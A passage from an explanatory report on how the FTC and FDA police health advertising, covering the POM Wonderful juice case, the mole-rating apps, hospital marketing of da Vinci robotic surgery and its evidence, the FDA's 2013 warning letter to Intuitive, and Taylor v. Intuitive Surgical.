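| Erectile dysfunction, 53 men, placebo trial | Narrowly missed significance on a single question, and showed no benefit on a validated questionnaire | Only the answers to the single question |

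On the single question in the last study, 47% of the men reported improvement after drinking the juice and 32% after the placebo. A magazine advertisement described this as a 50% greater likelihood of improvement. The arithmetic is about right, but the advertisement left out the results of the study's questionnaire, which researchers had shown to be statistically reliable. The probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed was 5.8% on the question and 72% on the questionnaire.

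Some POM advertisements used cautious words such as "promising," "initial" and "preliminary." The FTC found that these words do not correct an otherwise glowing description, and that "promising" makes a study sound better. It also found that boasting about tens of millions of dollars of research made the evidence seem settled. A company would need to tell readers plainly that the evidence was inconclusive.

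In January 2013 the Commission held POM liable. Its order barred the company from claiming that any food, drug or supplement treats or prevents any disease without at least two randomized controlled trials showing significant results. The appeals court upheld the finding of deception and agreed that the Commission could require one trial, but it rejected the blanket requirement for two.

Judge Srinivasan worried that always requiring two trials would keep true information from consumers. A single large, well-run trial, backed by other kinds of research, might convince every expert in a field, and POM would still have had to stay silent or call the evidence inconclusive. The FTC's own experts had testified that heart disease claims needed two trials but that one could be enough for the other two conditions. Most of the earlier litigated orders requiring two trials involved comparisons between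 painkillers, where a single result is less reliable because pain is subjective. The court did not rule out a two-trial requirement where the FTC can justify it.

The Commission had also argued that POM's history of choosing favorable studies justified a stricter rule. The court replied that the order already required POM to consider the whole body of evidence. Arithmetic supports the court. Suppose a product does nothing, and a trial succeeds if it favors the product at the usual 5% significance level. About 2.5% of trials will succeed by chance, because the other half of the 5% will favor the placebo. The chance that two trials both succeed is only 1 in 1,600, which is the argument for requiring a second trial. But that figure assumes the company ran only two. If it ran 100, it would have a 92% chance of at least one success and a 72% chance of at least two. POM's studies covered many different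 questions, and many were not randomized trials, so these figures do not describe POM. But they show that requiring a certain number of successful trials offers little protection unless someone also counts the failures. Similarly, a leaderboard score means little without the number of variants tested.

FTC staff wrote in the 2022 guidance that no specific number of trials is necessary and that quality matters more than quantity. Industry still objected to the general expectation of randomized trials. *Misguided*, a critique by the law firm Kelley Drye, argued that the FTC had dropped the flexibility of its 1998 guide and now accepted no other form of evidence. That overstates the change, because the guidance has an exception, though a narrow one, for observational studies. The Council for Responsible Nutrition, a trade group for supplement makers, asked the FTC in its *Petition to Clarify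 Certain Aspects of Health Products Compliance Guidance* to state that the law contains no bright-line trial requirement. The guidance does not have the force of law, so the FTC would have to prove in each case that experts would expect a trial.

Xlear, which makes a xylitol nasal spray, challenged the substantiation requirement itself. It argued that the FTC had exceeded its powers because the FTC Act prohibits deceptive practices but does not mention unsubstantiated claims. It relied on *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that stopped courts from deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes. In July 2026 a federal judge in Utah dismissed the suit because the FTC had no action pending against the company, which left no concrete dispute to decide. Gordon, Rothermel and colleagues (2026), in *Xlear Challenge to FTC Health Claims Substantiation Standard Dismissed*, expect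 the argument to return when the FTC next sues an advertiser. The requirement stands for now, but its legal basis is less secure than when the court decided POM.

The FTC also has less choice than it did about where to bring cases. The POM case began before one of the agency's own administrative judges. In March 2026, in a case against the tax software company Intuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi ruled that the Constitution requires the FTC to bring false advertising cases in federal court. According to *The Ad Standard* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Simpson Thacher, the ruling is limited to that region, but companies elsewhere are likely to raise the same objection.

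### Two apps that rated moles

MelApp and Mole Detective, two phone apps from the early 2010s, show how the FDA's and the FTC's tests apply to the same product. A user photographed a mole and entered some other information, and the app rated the risk of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, as low, medium or high. Health Discovery Corporation sold MelApp for $1.99. Kristi Kimball's company developed Mole Detective. Avrom Lasarow, a British businessman, and his company later took over its marketing and charged up to $4.99. In February 2015 the FTC announced cases against the marketers of both apps.

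The FTC brought these cases, so the FDA analysis here is hypothetical. FDA reviewers would first ask what the apps were for. The makers' melanoma claims pointed clearly to diagnosis, which would make the apps medical devices. *FTC Targets Mobile App Makers over Cancer Detection Claims*, a note from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, described both as mobile medical apps. The reviewers would then ask whether the FDA had cleared or approved either app for assessing melanoma. If an app needed this permission and lacked it, selling it would be unlawful, and the agency would not have to test the app on any photographs. If a maker had clearance only for storing dated pictures to show a doctor, the melanoma claim would go beyond that clearance.

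The FDA could also look for misleading labeling. A screen that rates a mole "low" risk without stating how many melanomas the app misses might omit a material fact under section 201(n). The fair balance rule would not apply, because the apps were not prescription drugs. The brief statement of risks would be required only if the FDA had restricted the apps.

The FTC began by identifying the advertisements' claims. It alleged that the marketers claimed their apps accurately analyzed melanoma risk, even at an early stage. According to the FTC, Health Discovery also claimed that MelApp's accuracy was scientifically proven, which is an establishment claim. Most of the Pfizer factors favor requiring strong evidence here, because the apps concerned cancer and users had no way to check a "low" rating. Someone who trusted a wrong "low" rating might delay seeing a doctor until the cancer had spread,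 which is far worse than losing $1.99. A cheap app that worked would be valuable, which is a reason not to set the standard impossibly high. But researchers can test such an app by comparing its ratings with the diagnoses of real patients' moles.

The FTC charged that the marketers lacked adequate evidence for their claims. Kimball and Health Discovery settled, agreeing not to claim that an app or other device detects melanoma unless that device had undergone human clinical testing. Kimball gave up $3,930 and Health Discovery about $18,000. Lasarow settled in August 2015, and the court suspended a judgment of about $58,600 against him, according to the FTC. The orders did not ban the apps, so a company could still sell one as a photo diary if it made only claims it could support.

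The Commission's votes were 4–1. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Maureen K. Ohlhausen* (2015), Ohlhausen agreed that the companies could not show that their apps did better than people checking their own moles. But she objected that the complaints never settled what the advertisements had promised, asking, "Accurate compared to what?" The majority thought consumers could reasonably take the apps to be as accurate as a dermatologist. Ohlhausen pointed out that both apps urged users to keep seeing dermatologists, and she wanted evidence of how consumers had read the advertisements. She feared that if the FTC read modest claims as ambitious ones, it would demand too much evidence and discourage useful health apps.

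The majority answered that a company whose app was accurate 60% of the time could advertise 60% accuracy. But an accuracy figure alone can mislead buyers. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 moles that people photograph are melanomas. An app that rates every mole "low" is right 990 times, so it is 99% accurate, but it misses every melanoma. Another app catches nine of the ten melanomas but wrongly flags 396 of the 990 harmless moles. It is right 603 times, so it is about 60% accurate. A buyer who compared only the two percentages would choose the first app.

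Ohlhausen was therefore right that "accurate" has little meaning without a comparison, and even a true percentage may mislead unless the seller gives the rates of missed cancers and false alarms. But her objection would not have cleared these companies, because by her own account they lacked proof even of the weaker claim that the apps worked better than an unaided look in the mirror. The disagreement matters more for a future company with a modest but useful product that needs to know what it can claim.

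### The authorized label and the evidence on file

FDA staff can compare a new claim with the list of uses the agency has authorized. The FTC has no such list, so it must determine what consumers took the advertisement to mean and then judge whether the evidence the seller had when it ran was good enough to support that message.

The two agencies can reach opposite conclusions about the same claim. If the maker of the hair-removal laser had an excellent trial showing that it also fades scars, that trial could satisfy the FTC, but the maker would still have a problem with the FDA until the agency reviewed the evidence and granted a new clearance. The FTC also treats the FDA's decisions as evidence. For example, its staff presume that a health claim for a food is substantiated if it meets the FDA's test of "significant scientific agreement."

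With an authorized label, most of the work happens at the beginning. The seller pays for the studies and the FDA examines them once, so later checks take comparatively little effort. The FTC repeats the work for each case, often with new experts. It filed its complaint against POM in September 2010, about seven years after the disputed advertising began, and the appeals court did not rule until January 2015. But the FTC's approach lets a seller with good evidence make a new claim without waiting for an agency to agree.

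In the POM case, FTC lawyers tried to combine the two standards by asking the Commission to bar POM from making disease claims without prior FDA approval. The Commission refused and relied on clinical trials instead, which it could do because cardiologists and urologists testified about what their fields accept as proof. The FTC's standard depends on professional agreement about what counts as good evidence, just as the FDA's depends on an authorized use.

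## What did robotic surgery marketing claim, and what did the evidence show?

Professional agreement about evidence helps a regulator only if the profession has gathered some evidence. When American hospitals began advertising the da Vinci robot, surgeons knew little about whether it served patients better than the operations it replaced, and the FDA had cleared it without requiring an answer. Hospitals still promised less pain, faster recovery and even improved cancer control. Researchers have since tested many of those promises.

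### How the robot spread

The da Vinci surgical robot grew out of work that DARPA, the US defense research agency, funded in the 1990s on robots that would let surgeons operate on soldiers from a distance. In 1995 the surgeon Frederic Moll and two partners licensed the technology and founded the company that became Intuitive Surgical. They were less interested in remote surgery than in the instruments, whose jointed tips move like a human wrist. *Diffusion and adoption of the surgical robot in urology*, a review of the robot's history, notes that Intuitive's 1998 filing with securities regulators did not mention prostate removal, which soon became the robot's best-known use.

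Urologists adopted robotic surgery very quickly. According to *Tracking the Rise of Robotic Surgery for Prostate Cancer* (2011), an article in the National Cancer Institute's *NCI Cancer Bulletin*, robots assisted in about 9,000 of the roughly 60,000 prostate removals performed on American men in 2004, or 15%. In 2008, they assisted in about 58,000 of roughly 88,000, or 66%. Harvard Health's *Hospitals mislead patients about robotic surgery* puts the 2008 share above 80%, but it relies on the same research, and the counts do not support the higher figure.

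Over the period, the annual number of robotic prostate removals rose by 49,000, while other kinds fell by about 21,000. As a result, 28,000 more men a year were having the operation, although new cases of prostate cancer had declined slightly. Some of these men might otherwise have chosen to have a slow-growing tumor monitored, though William Lowrance, a urologic cancer surgeon at the University of Utah, called that possibility "speculative."

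The robot solved a problem for urologists. In open surgery, the surgeon works through one long cut. In laparoscopic (keyhole) surgery, the surgeon uses long hand-held instruments through several small cuts. This is so difficult for the prostate that surgeons needed an estimated 200 to 750 operations to become competent. With the robot, they needed about 40 to bring the operation under four hours. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is wide. Most men had therefore been having open surgery, whereas gynecologists had been doing keyhole operations for two decades. An advertisement promising smaller cuts and less blood loss could therefore be reasonable for prostate surgery but misleading for a hysterectomy.

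Intuitive and the hospitals that bought its robots both gained when surgeons did more operations with them. Intuitive earns most of its revenue from replacement instruments and service contracts, not from the robots. According to the National Cancer Institute's article, a robot cost a hospital $1.2 million to $1.7 million, plus about $150,000 a year for maintenance and about $2,000 in disposable equipment per operation. Hospitals received no extra payment for using it. If a hospital buys a robot for $1.5 million and keeps it for ten years, the purchase and maintenance cost $300,000 a year. The robot then adds $5,000 to each operation, including disposable equipment, if surgeons use it 100 times a year, but only $3,000 if they use it 300 times, so the hospital has a strong reason to advertise it.

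### What hospitals told patients

Marty Makary, a Johns Hopkins surgeon who became FDA commissioner in 2025, led the best-known study of this advertising, *Robotic Surgery Claims on United States Hospital Websites*. In June 2010, his team visited the websites of 400 randomly chosen hospitals and recorded whether each site described robotic surgery, how prominently, and whether it used Intuitive's pictures or text. They also noted any claims that robotic surgery was superior, what it was compared with, and whether the site gave supporting data or mentioned specific risks.

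About 164 of the hospitals studied, or 41%, described robotic surgery, and more than a third of those did so on their home page. According to the study's abstract, 86% of them claimed clinical superiority, although HealthDay (2011) and other news outlets reported 89% when the study first appeared. Almost a third claimed better cancer control. Only 2%, or about three hospitals, told readers what they were comparing the robot with, and none mentioned a risk.

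In *The commercialization of robotic surgery*, Schiavone, Kuo and colleagues (2012) looked only at gynecologic operations, such as hysterectomy. They examined the websites of 432 hospitals with more than 200 beds and found robotic gynecologic marketing on 192 of them. Their results closely match those of Makary's team.

| What the website said | Makary's team, all robotic surgery (about 164 sites) | Schiavone and colleagues, gynecologic surgery (192 sites) |
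|---|---|---|
| Less pain | 85% | 88% |
| Shorter recovery | 86% | 91% |
| Less scarring | 80% | 75% |
| Less blood loss | 78% | 76% |
| What the robot was compared with | 2% | 48% |
| Any risks or complications | 0% | 1.6% |

The two samples differed most in how often sites named the operation they were comparing the robot with. Nearly half of the gynecologic sites did, against almost none in the broader sample. The two teams may have counted comparisons differently, so gynecology departments were not necessarily more careful. Kaunitz (2012) notes in *Are hospital claims about the robotic approach to gynecologic surgery based on reliable data*, a commentary for gynecologists, that only 14.6% of the gynecologic sites offered any evidence-based data. About a quarter called the robot the most effective approach.

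Some of the wording was puffery, such as "cutting edge," and some appealed to emotion, such as "you owe it to yourself" (O'Reilly, 2012, *Hospital websites don't tell whole story on robot-assisted surgery*). Jason Wright, the study's senior author and a surgeon who had done more than 70 robotic operations, told O'Reilly that most of the claims were "not outright lies" and not deceptive, but that patients might not get the full picture. The FTC's test also covers omissions, though, and a list of benefits with no risks or comparison is a likely candidate for a deceptive omission. The American Hospital Association advised its members to disclose risks that might affect a patient's decision, so most of these hospitals' pages fell short of their own trade association's guidance.

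Websites about robotic prostate surgery were less one-sided. Mirkin, Lowrance and colleagues (2012), in *Direct-to-consumer internet promotion of robotic prostatectomy exhibits varying quality of information*, searched Google for popular terms and read the first page of results, as a patient might. Many sites claimed benefits that comparative studies did not support, but only 42% failed to mention any risk. The sampling probably explains part of the difference, since hospitals and doctors ran only 71% of these sites, while the other two teams examined only hospitals.

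What patients find also depends on the search terms they use. Wong and Wang (2017), in *Quantifying Discrepancies between the Internet and Academic Literature Regarding Robotic Prostatectomy*, examined sites from three search engines and found that 78% mentioned benefits and 34% mentioned risks. Risks were mentioned more often when they used a more technical search term, so patients who already knew the medical vocabulary were more likely to find balanced pages.

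More recent evidence concerns a different kind of robot, which helps surgeons place artificial joints. In *Quality and readability of patient information on robotic-assisted hip arthroplasty*, published in April 2026, Venosa, Romanini and colleagues had three reviewers grade 27 patient websites with a standard 80-point questionnaire on health information quality. The average score was 45, and private hospitals' sites scored lowest. Many sites did not discuss risks or alternatives in a balanced way, and only 18% disclosed conflicts of interest. The sample is small and covers several countries, but it gives no sign that hospitals have stopped presenting robotic surgery one-sidedly.

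### Who wrote the claims?

Intuitive disputed the criticism. Chris Simmonds, its senior director of marketing services, told HealthDay in 2011 that the benefits were well documented and that length of stay, blood loss, complications and cancer control were "all better" with the robot. He acknowledged that the company supplied hospitals with ready-made marketing material. Live Science's *Despite Claims, No Evidence that Robotic Surgery Is Better Than Traditional* reported Makary's account that Intuitive offered hospital marketing departments a DVD of web-ready content, which often left out the risks, the added cost and the longer operating time.

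By late 2013, Intuitive also faced FDA scrutiny and injury lawsuits. It now emphasized to CMAJ, the Canadian Medical Association's journal, that it could not control how hospitals marketed the robot and that its own material was "fair and balanced." That phrase echoes the fair balance rule, which did not apply to Intuitive.

Intuitive could not stop hospitals from exaggerating, but it was responsible for the text it wrote. Responsibility for the missing risks is harder to assign. Hospitals might have copied the benefits and left out the warnings, or Intuitive might have supplied only the benefits. Makary's account points to Intuitive, but only a line-by-line comparison of its material with the hospitals' pages could settle who left out the risks. Simmonds's statement is easier to judge because he made it on the company's behalf. It included the claim with the least support, which was about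 cancer control.

### Better than which operation?

Makary told reporters in 2011 that none of the ten randomized trials of robotic surgery had shown it was better than traditional surgery. He said none had compared robotic with conventional surgery in urology or gynecology, which accounted for 80% of robotic operations in the United States. Observational studies generally agreed that patients lost less blood and went home sooner after robotic prostate surgery than after open surgery. Lowrance saw no clear answer on cancer control, urinary control or sexual function. A hospital that in 2010 promised shorter stays than with open surgery therefore had some evidence for its claim, but one that promised better cancer control had very little.

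Patient demand for the robot, which rested partly on unproven claims, made those claims harder to test. Ash Tewari, a surgeon at Weill Cornell in New York, had permission to run a randomized trial comparing robotic and open prostate surgery, but it never started because too few patients would accept being assigned to surgery without the robot.

Researchers in Brisbane, Australia, did what Tewari could not and randomly assigned 326 men to robotic or open prostate surgery. *The Lancet* published their early results in 2016.

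| Outcome | Robotic | Open | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average blood loss | 444 ml | 1,338 ml | Yes |
| Average hospital stay | 1.6 days | 3.3 days | Yes |
| Complications after surgery | 4% | 9% | Narrowly missed significance |
| Cancer cells at the edge of the removed tissue | 15% | 10% | No |
| Urinary function at 12 weeks, out of 100 | 82.5 | 83.8 | No |
| Sexual function at 12 weeks, out of 100 | 38.9 | 35.0 | No |

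Men who had robotic surgery reported less pain in the first week than men who had open surgery. After two years, urinary and sexual function were still similar. Blood tests suggested that cancer had returned in 3% of the robotic group and 9% of the open group, but the researchers urged caution because the trial had not standardized treatment after surgery. One surgeon did all the open operations and another did all the robotic ones, so differences in the results could reflect the surgeons as well as the methods.

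The Brisbane trial supports the advertisements' modest claims about blood loss, hospital stay and early pain. It does not support the faster return of continence and sexual function promised on 43% of the sites in Wong and Wang's study, and many men worry most about those outcomes.

Ordinary keyhole surgery was the fairer comparison for hysterectomy, and robotic surgery did worse against it. Kaunitz describes a randomized trial of 95 women in which robotic hysterectomy took an average of 106 minutes, compared with 75 for keyhole hysterectomy. Blood loss, complications, painkiller use and return to normal activity were similar. In a trial of 78 women having surgery for vaginal prolapse, the robotic operation took 67 minutes longer and cost $1,936 more. Women needed anti-inflammatory painkillers for a median of 20 days after it, compared with 11 after keyhole surgery. That is the opposite of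 what 88% of the gynecologic websites promised, although a single-hospital trial of 78 patients isn't conclusive.

Wright, who had helped count the website claims, then led a 2013 study in *JAMA* that used the records of about 265,000 women who had hysterectomies for noncancerous conditions. Complication rates were almost identical, at 5.5% with the robot and 5.3% with keyhole surgery. Women who had robotic operations were less likely to stay in the hospital for more than two days, but their operations cost $2,189 more. The study was not randomized, so surgeons may have chosen the robot for different kinds of patients. Even so, a large safety advantage should have been visible in a sample this size.

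Gallbladder removal was one of the two examples in the da Vinci's original clearance, and a safety concern about using the robot for it emerged much later. *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a 2025 study, discusses higher rates of bile duct injury with the robot than with ordinary keyhole surgery. This injury is rare but serious, and it can require major repair surgery. The study lists reasons hospitals and surgeons might choose the robot anyway, including more comfortable working positions, an extra arm for surgeons who lack an assistant, and its value as "a marketing tool to attract patients." The first two are real advantages, but mainly for the surgeon.

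Across these operations, claims of less blood loss, shorter stays and less early pain mostly hold against open surgery, but the advantages mostly shrink or disappear against keyhole surgery. Because the comparison was missing, a patient who read "less pain" on a hysterectomy page could not tell whether the hospital meant less than after open surgery or less than after the keyhole operation she was likely to be offered instead. But Warner Huh, a cancer surgeon in Alabama, said that very obese patients often needed open surgery because surgeons could not use ordinary keyhole surgery on them. Among those women at his center, complications fell from 5–10% with open surgery to 1–2% with the robot. The "less pain" claim was reasonable for these patients, but most hospital pages were written for everyone.

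### The cancer claims

The most serious claim on the websites was that robotic surgery controls cancer better. For cervical cancer, the evidence showed worse results for minimally invasive surgery, which includes both ordinary keyhole and robotic operations, than for open surgery. The LACC trial, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2018, randomly assigned 631 women with early cervical cancer to open or minimally invasive removal of the uterus and surrounding tissue. After four and a half years, 86.0% of the women in the minimally invasive group were alive without a recurrence, compared with 96.5% in the open group. Three-year survival was 93.8% in the minimally invasive group and 99.0% in the open group.

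LACC is weaker evidence about robotic surgery than about minimally invasive surgery in general. Only 15.6% of the women who had a minimally invasive operation, about 45 people, had a robotic one, too few to show whether robotic surgery had the same problem. An observational study in the same issue of the journal adds a little evidence. Most of its minimally invasive operations were robotic, and women who had minimally invasive surgery died more often than those who had open surgery. Those women were not randomly assigned, but the two studies together gave surgeons good reason to doubt any advertisement that promised better control of cervical cancer.

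For rectal cancer, by contrast, the evidence favors robotic surgery. A Chinese trial called REAL, whose long-term results appeared in *JAMA* in 2025, randomly assigned more than 1,200 patients to robotic or ordinary keyhole surgery. Within three years, cancer had come back in or near the pelvis in 1.6% of the robotic group and 4.0% of the keyhole group. Fewer patients in the robotic group also had complications after surgery. This is the strongest support so far for an early marketing claim, and it compares the robot with keyhole surgery, which is harder to improve on than open surgery. The surgeons were very experienced, though, so the benefit may be smaller at a typical hospital.

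REAL does not justify a hospital's 2010 promise of better cancer control, because it came 15 years later and concerned only one cancer. Published studies also deserve some caution. *The ethical landscape of robot-assisted surgery*, a 2025 review, cites several authors who found that researchers with industry ties reported more favorable results or exaggerated them, which fits Cochrane's findings on sponsored trials in general.

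### Did patients believe the advertising?

The website studies measured what hospitals said, not whether patients read those pages, believed them or chose surgery because of them. They also left out other channels. Insurance Journal's *Marketing, Not Medicine, Boosts Robotic Surgery, Misrepresents Safety* (2013) describes billboards, YouTube videos, and radio and television advertisements. Counting claims gives the same result for a careful page and a reckless one if both say "less pain." Rapid adoption after heavy advertising suggests that the advertising may have contributed, but surgeons had their own reasons to switch, and many patients heard about the robot from friends.

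In a small Canadian experiment, *The impact of marketing language on patient preference for robot-assisted surgery* (2015), researchers asked 38 people at a surgery clinic to imagine that they had colon cancer and to choose between robotic and keyhole surgery twice, each time with a different description. One description called the robot "innovative" and "state-of-the-art," and the other disclosed that the evidence was uncertain. Twelve people (32%) chose the robot after reading the marketing description but not after reading the other. Because the descriptions differed in both ways, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the flattering words from the effect of disclosing uncertainty. This matters to regulators because they could ban terms like "state-of-the-art" or require a disclosure, and these are different rules.

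Tae Jung Yoon and Tongil Kim studied patients' actual choices by combining the records of about 140,000 Florida patients from 2011 to 2015 with data on television advertising. They compared areas near the borders between television markets, where similar people saw different advertisements. Each additional dollar that hospitals spent on advertising per 100 residents in a quarter raised the likelihood that a patient would choose the robot by 13.9%, according to Stone's press release about the study, *Will You Let a Robot Assist in Surgery on You*. If that increase is relative, it would raise the share of patients choosing the robot from, for example, 20% to about 23%.

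This is good evidence that the advertising worked, but it does not show that the advertising misled anyone. Some viewers may simply have learned of a suitable option. Yoon and Kim found that patients who had robotic surgery left the hospital about five hours earlier, and they thought advertising could benefit patients who paid little of the cost themselves. Kim still suggested that regulators consider requiring advertisements for high-tech surgery to disclose risks, as drug advertisements do.

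Surveys suggest the public believed only part of the marketing. *From expectations to experiences* (Jauniaux, Anand and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 18 studies with 4,033 participants and found that people generally expected robotic surgery to be more precise and recovery to be faster. But in several studies, 10% to 30% of participants thought the robot operated by itself, and in one study 72% thought robotic surgery was more likely than keyhole surgery to involve a surgical error. Hospital websites that explained neither the risks nor the surgeon's role could have left patients too hopeful about the benefits and worried about the wrong risks.

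Misplaced confidence in the robot may also affect which surgeon patients choose. David Samadi, who ran robotic surgery at Mount Sinai in New York, told HealthDay that skill and experience were the key to a successful operation and that inexperienced surgeons were sometimes using the robot. Yet *Patient Perceptions of Robotic-Assisted Hip and Knee Arthroplasty Among Orthopaedic Outpatient Attendees* cites a survey in which nearly half of respondents preferred a surgeon who did few operations but used a robot to one who did many without it.

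## What did regulators and courts do about robotic surgery?

The FDA reviewed the da Vinci before hospitals advertised it, but the review didn't cover most of what hospitals later promised. After the first clearance in 2000, for operations such as gallbladder removal, Intuitive sought clearance for prostate removal, hysterectomy and bowel surgery. In January 2026, according to Intuitive's *Da Vinci 5 Cleared for Cardiac Procedures* (2026), the FDA added some heart operations to the cleared uses of the da Vinci 5, years after it had cleared earlier models for heart and chest surgery. The FDA explained in *Caution with Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices in Mastectomy* (2021) that its clearances for hysterectomy, prostate removal and colon removal were based on 30 days of patient follow-up.

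Thirty days is long enough to count infections, bleeding and repeat operations, but far too short to find out whether a cancer has come back. Surgeons remove the whole prostate mainly to treat cancer, so the FDA had cleared the robot for a cancer operation without judging how well it controlled cancer. The robots' labeling acknowledged this, but patients rarely see a surgical device's labeling. Almost a third of the hospital websites that Makary's team studied promised better cancer control.

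### The 2013 warning letter

When the FDA did act against Intuitive in 2013, it was over safety information that the company had not passed on. Investigators inspected its California facility that April and May. The resulting *Warning Letter* (2013), dated July 16, lists four times that Intuitive wrote to customers about a safety problem without telling the agency. Device makers must report such corrections within 10 working days. Intuitive sent three of the four letters in October 2011 and reported them in April 2013, about 18 months later.

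One letter concerned tip covers on electrical instruments, after current had arced through damaged covers and injured patients. Another gave hospitals instructions for inspecting and flushing instruments. A third, from January 2013, changed the manual for operations through the mouth and warned against using the robot on children.

The remaining letter came closest to the subject of advertising. In it, Intuitive told customers that the FDA had not cleared the robot for removing the thyroid gland. The FDA described the robot as "promoted" for that operation but did not say by whom, and noted that Intuitive knew of complaints about thyroid operations. Promotion of an uncleared use is usually the easiest violation for the FDA to prove, yet the agency charged Intuitive only with failing to report the correction. That failure made the robot misbranded, because section 502 also covers devices whose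 makers withhold required safety information.

The FDA also objected to how Intuitive had handled a known hazard. Surgeons often cleaned electrified instruments inside the patient, and the FDA counted 82 reports linked to injuries from this practice in 2010 and 2011. Intuitive's instructions warned against it, but the agency said a warning did not excuse the company from considering the problem in its design process.

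FDA staff had raised the same reporting failures with Intuitive in 2002 and 2008. Two days after the 2013 letter, Intuitive disclosed it to investors and cut its forecast for that year's sales growth to between zero and 7%, according to ODT (2013), a trade magazine. The FDA closed the matter in April 2014 after deciding that Intuitive had fixed the violations, according to FDAnews' *FDA Closes Out Intuitive Surgical's Warning on Field Corrections*.

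### Counting the injuries

When a device malfunctions, hospitals must tell its maker, and the maker must tell the FDA, which publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. In 2013, Makary and his co-authors searched several databases for da Vinci injuries over nearly 12 years. The FDA had reports of 71 deaths and 174 injuries, but the researchers also found eight cases that were not properly reported, including five for which nobody had filed a report. KFF Health News' *As Robot-Assisted Surgery Expands, Are Patients And Providers Getting Enough Information* describes a patient who was injured and died in 2009. The FDA received a matching report in 2010, two weeks after *The Wall Street Journal* wrote about the case.

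Intuitive answered that it can report only the events it hears about, and it invited the researchers to run the same search for open and keyhole surgery. That was a reasonable challenge, because eight cases show that the reporting system missed some injuries, but not how many, or whether it missed more with the robot than with other methods.

In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016), Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues used software to sort every MAUDE report on surgical robots from 2000 through 2013. They found 10,624 reports, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. In 1,557 cases, broken or burnt pieces of an instrument fell into the patient. The reports equal about 0.6% of the roughly 1.75 million robotic operations performed in the United States over the same period, but that percentage is not a reliable estimate of how often something went wrong.

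That figure is a minimum. Hospitals that tracked their own robots found malfunctions in an average of 3% of operations, about six times the rate in the FDA's data. Injuries and deaths in MAUDE came to 0.08% of operations, while the lowest complication rate in earlier studies of robotic surgery was 2%.

The number of reports also depends on how much attention people are paying. By 2013, news coverage, lawsuits and the FDA's own inquiries had all drawn attention to the robot, and the FDA received 996 reports of deaths and injuries that year, about 65% of the 14-year total. But when Alemzadeh and colleagues sorted the events by the year they happened, the rate of deaths and injuries per operation had barely changed since 2007. Many of the 2013 reports must therefore have described older operations. A reader who saw only the yearly totals might have thought that the robot had suddenly become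 dangerous.

Uneven reporting can also make equally safe products look different. Suppose two surgical tools are each used in 100,000 operations and cause complications in 2,000 of them. If hospitals report one complication in 25 for the first tool and one in 100 for the second, the database will show 80 for the first and 20 for the second, making the first look four times as dangerous.

A report also doesn't establish what caused the harm. Alemzadeh and colleagues read the 86 death reports filed through 2012. The filers attributed half of the deaths to the ordinary risks of surgery and 7% to mistakes by the surgical team, and gave no cause for nearly a third. The FDA told KFF Health News that reports alone cannot establish how often something happens or how products compare. Reports are much more useful for finding a particular fault that the maker can then fix, such as a tip cover that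 lets current escape.

### Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical

By July 2013, Intuitive faced more than two dozen lawsuits alleging that it had not trained surgeons adequately, and it had won the first two, ODT reported. One case from this period, *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc*, later changed the law in Washington State through a state supreme court opinion (Owens, 2017).

In September 2008, Fred Taylor had his prostate removed at Harrison Medical Center to treat cancer. His surgeon had done 80 to 100 open prostate removals and two with the robot, both under supervision. Taylor was his first unsupervised robotic patient. Intuitive's training and manual advised against using the robot on someone like Taylor.

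| Intuitive's advice | Taylor's operation |
|---|---|
| Choose simple cases for the first unsupervised operations | The surgeon knew Taylor "was not an optimal candidate" |
| Choose patients with a body mass index below 30 | Taylor's was 39 |
| Avoid patients who have had lower abdominal surgery | Taylor had had three such operations |
| Tilt the patient steeply, head down | The surgeon did not, because of Taylor's weight |

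During the operation, Taylor suffered a tear in the wall of his rectum, and the team switched to open surgery to repair it. He then had respiratory failure, kidney failure and an infection. He was left incontinent and unable to walk without help, and he died about four years later. A doctor testified that the complications had hastened his death.

Taylor sued the surgeon, the surgeon's partner, their practice and the hospital, and later added Intuitive. Taylor's wife, Josette, continued the case after he died, and everyone except Intuitive settled before trial. The judge dismissed most of the claims against Intuitive, including one under Washington's consumer protection law, so the jury had to decide only whether Intuitive had given adequate warnings, not whether it had marketed the robot honestly.

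Much of the evidence concerned training. Intuitive required two supervised operations and let hospitals decide when a surgeon could work alone. Harrison accepted two, while one other Washington hospital required three and another required four. Experts testified that surgeons did not become confident with the robot until they had done 150 to 250 operations. A urologist testifying for Intuitive said that its course taught surgeons to start with thin patients who had never had abdominal surgery, and that Taylor's surgeon had been negligent. In 2013 the jury found that Intuitive had not been negligent in warning or instructing the surgeon.

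On appeal, Josette Taylor argued that the jury should also have considered whether Intuitive had warned the hospital. Melnick (2015) rejected this argument for a 2–1 majority of the state Court of Appeals in *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc*, relying on the "learned intermediary" doctrine. Under that doctrine, a company that makes a prescription product can meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor, who knows both the product and the patient. The majority reasoned that Intuitive had met its duty by warning the surgeon.

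The Washington Supreme Court disagreed in February 2017. State law requires adequate warnings "with the product," so Justice Owens concluded that they must go to the buyer. Warning the surgeon does not replace warning the hospital, because the surgeon is an intermediary only between the manufacturer and the patient. The hospital also has a legal duty to make sure its surgeons are competent, and it cannot set sensible rules for a machine whose dangers it does not know. Owens compared Intuitive to an airplane maker that gives the manual to the pilots but not to the airline.

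The court also made such cases easier to win. The trial judge had asked jurors whether Intuitive had been negligent, but the Supreme Court held that strict liability applies, so a company can be liable for inadequate warnings even if it was not negligent in preparing them. The court threw out the verdict and ordered a new trial.

Justice Madsen agreed that Intuitive had a duty to warn the hospital, Harrison, but dissented because she did not think a patient could sue over it. She wrote that Intuitive owed that duty to Harrison, and Josette Taylor had already settled with Harrison. Miller (2017), an appellate lawyer, called the decision "a significant and unwarranted expansion" of the law in *Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers' Duty to Warn*. Madsen's argument is strong if the duty exists only to protect the buyer. The majority thought it existed to protect patients,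 who suffer if a hospital approves a surgeon without knowing the risks. On that view, it makes little sense to leave enforcement to the hospital.

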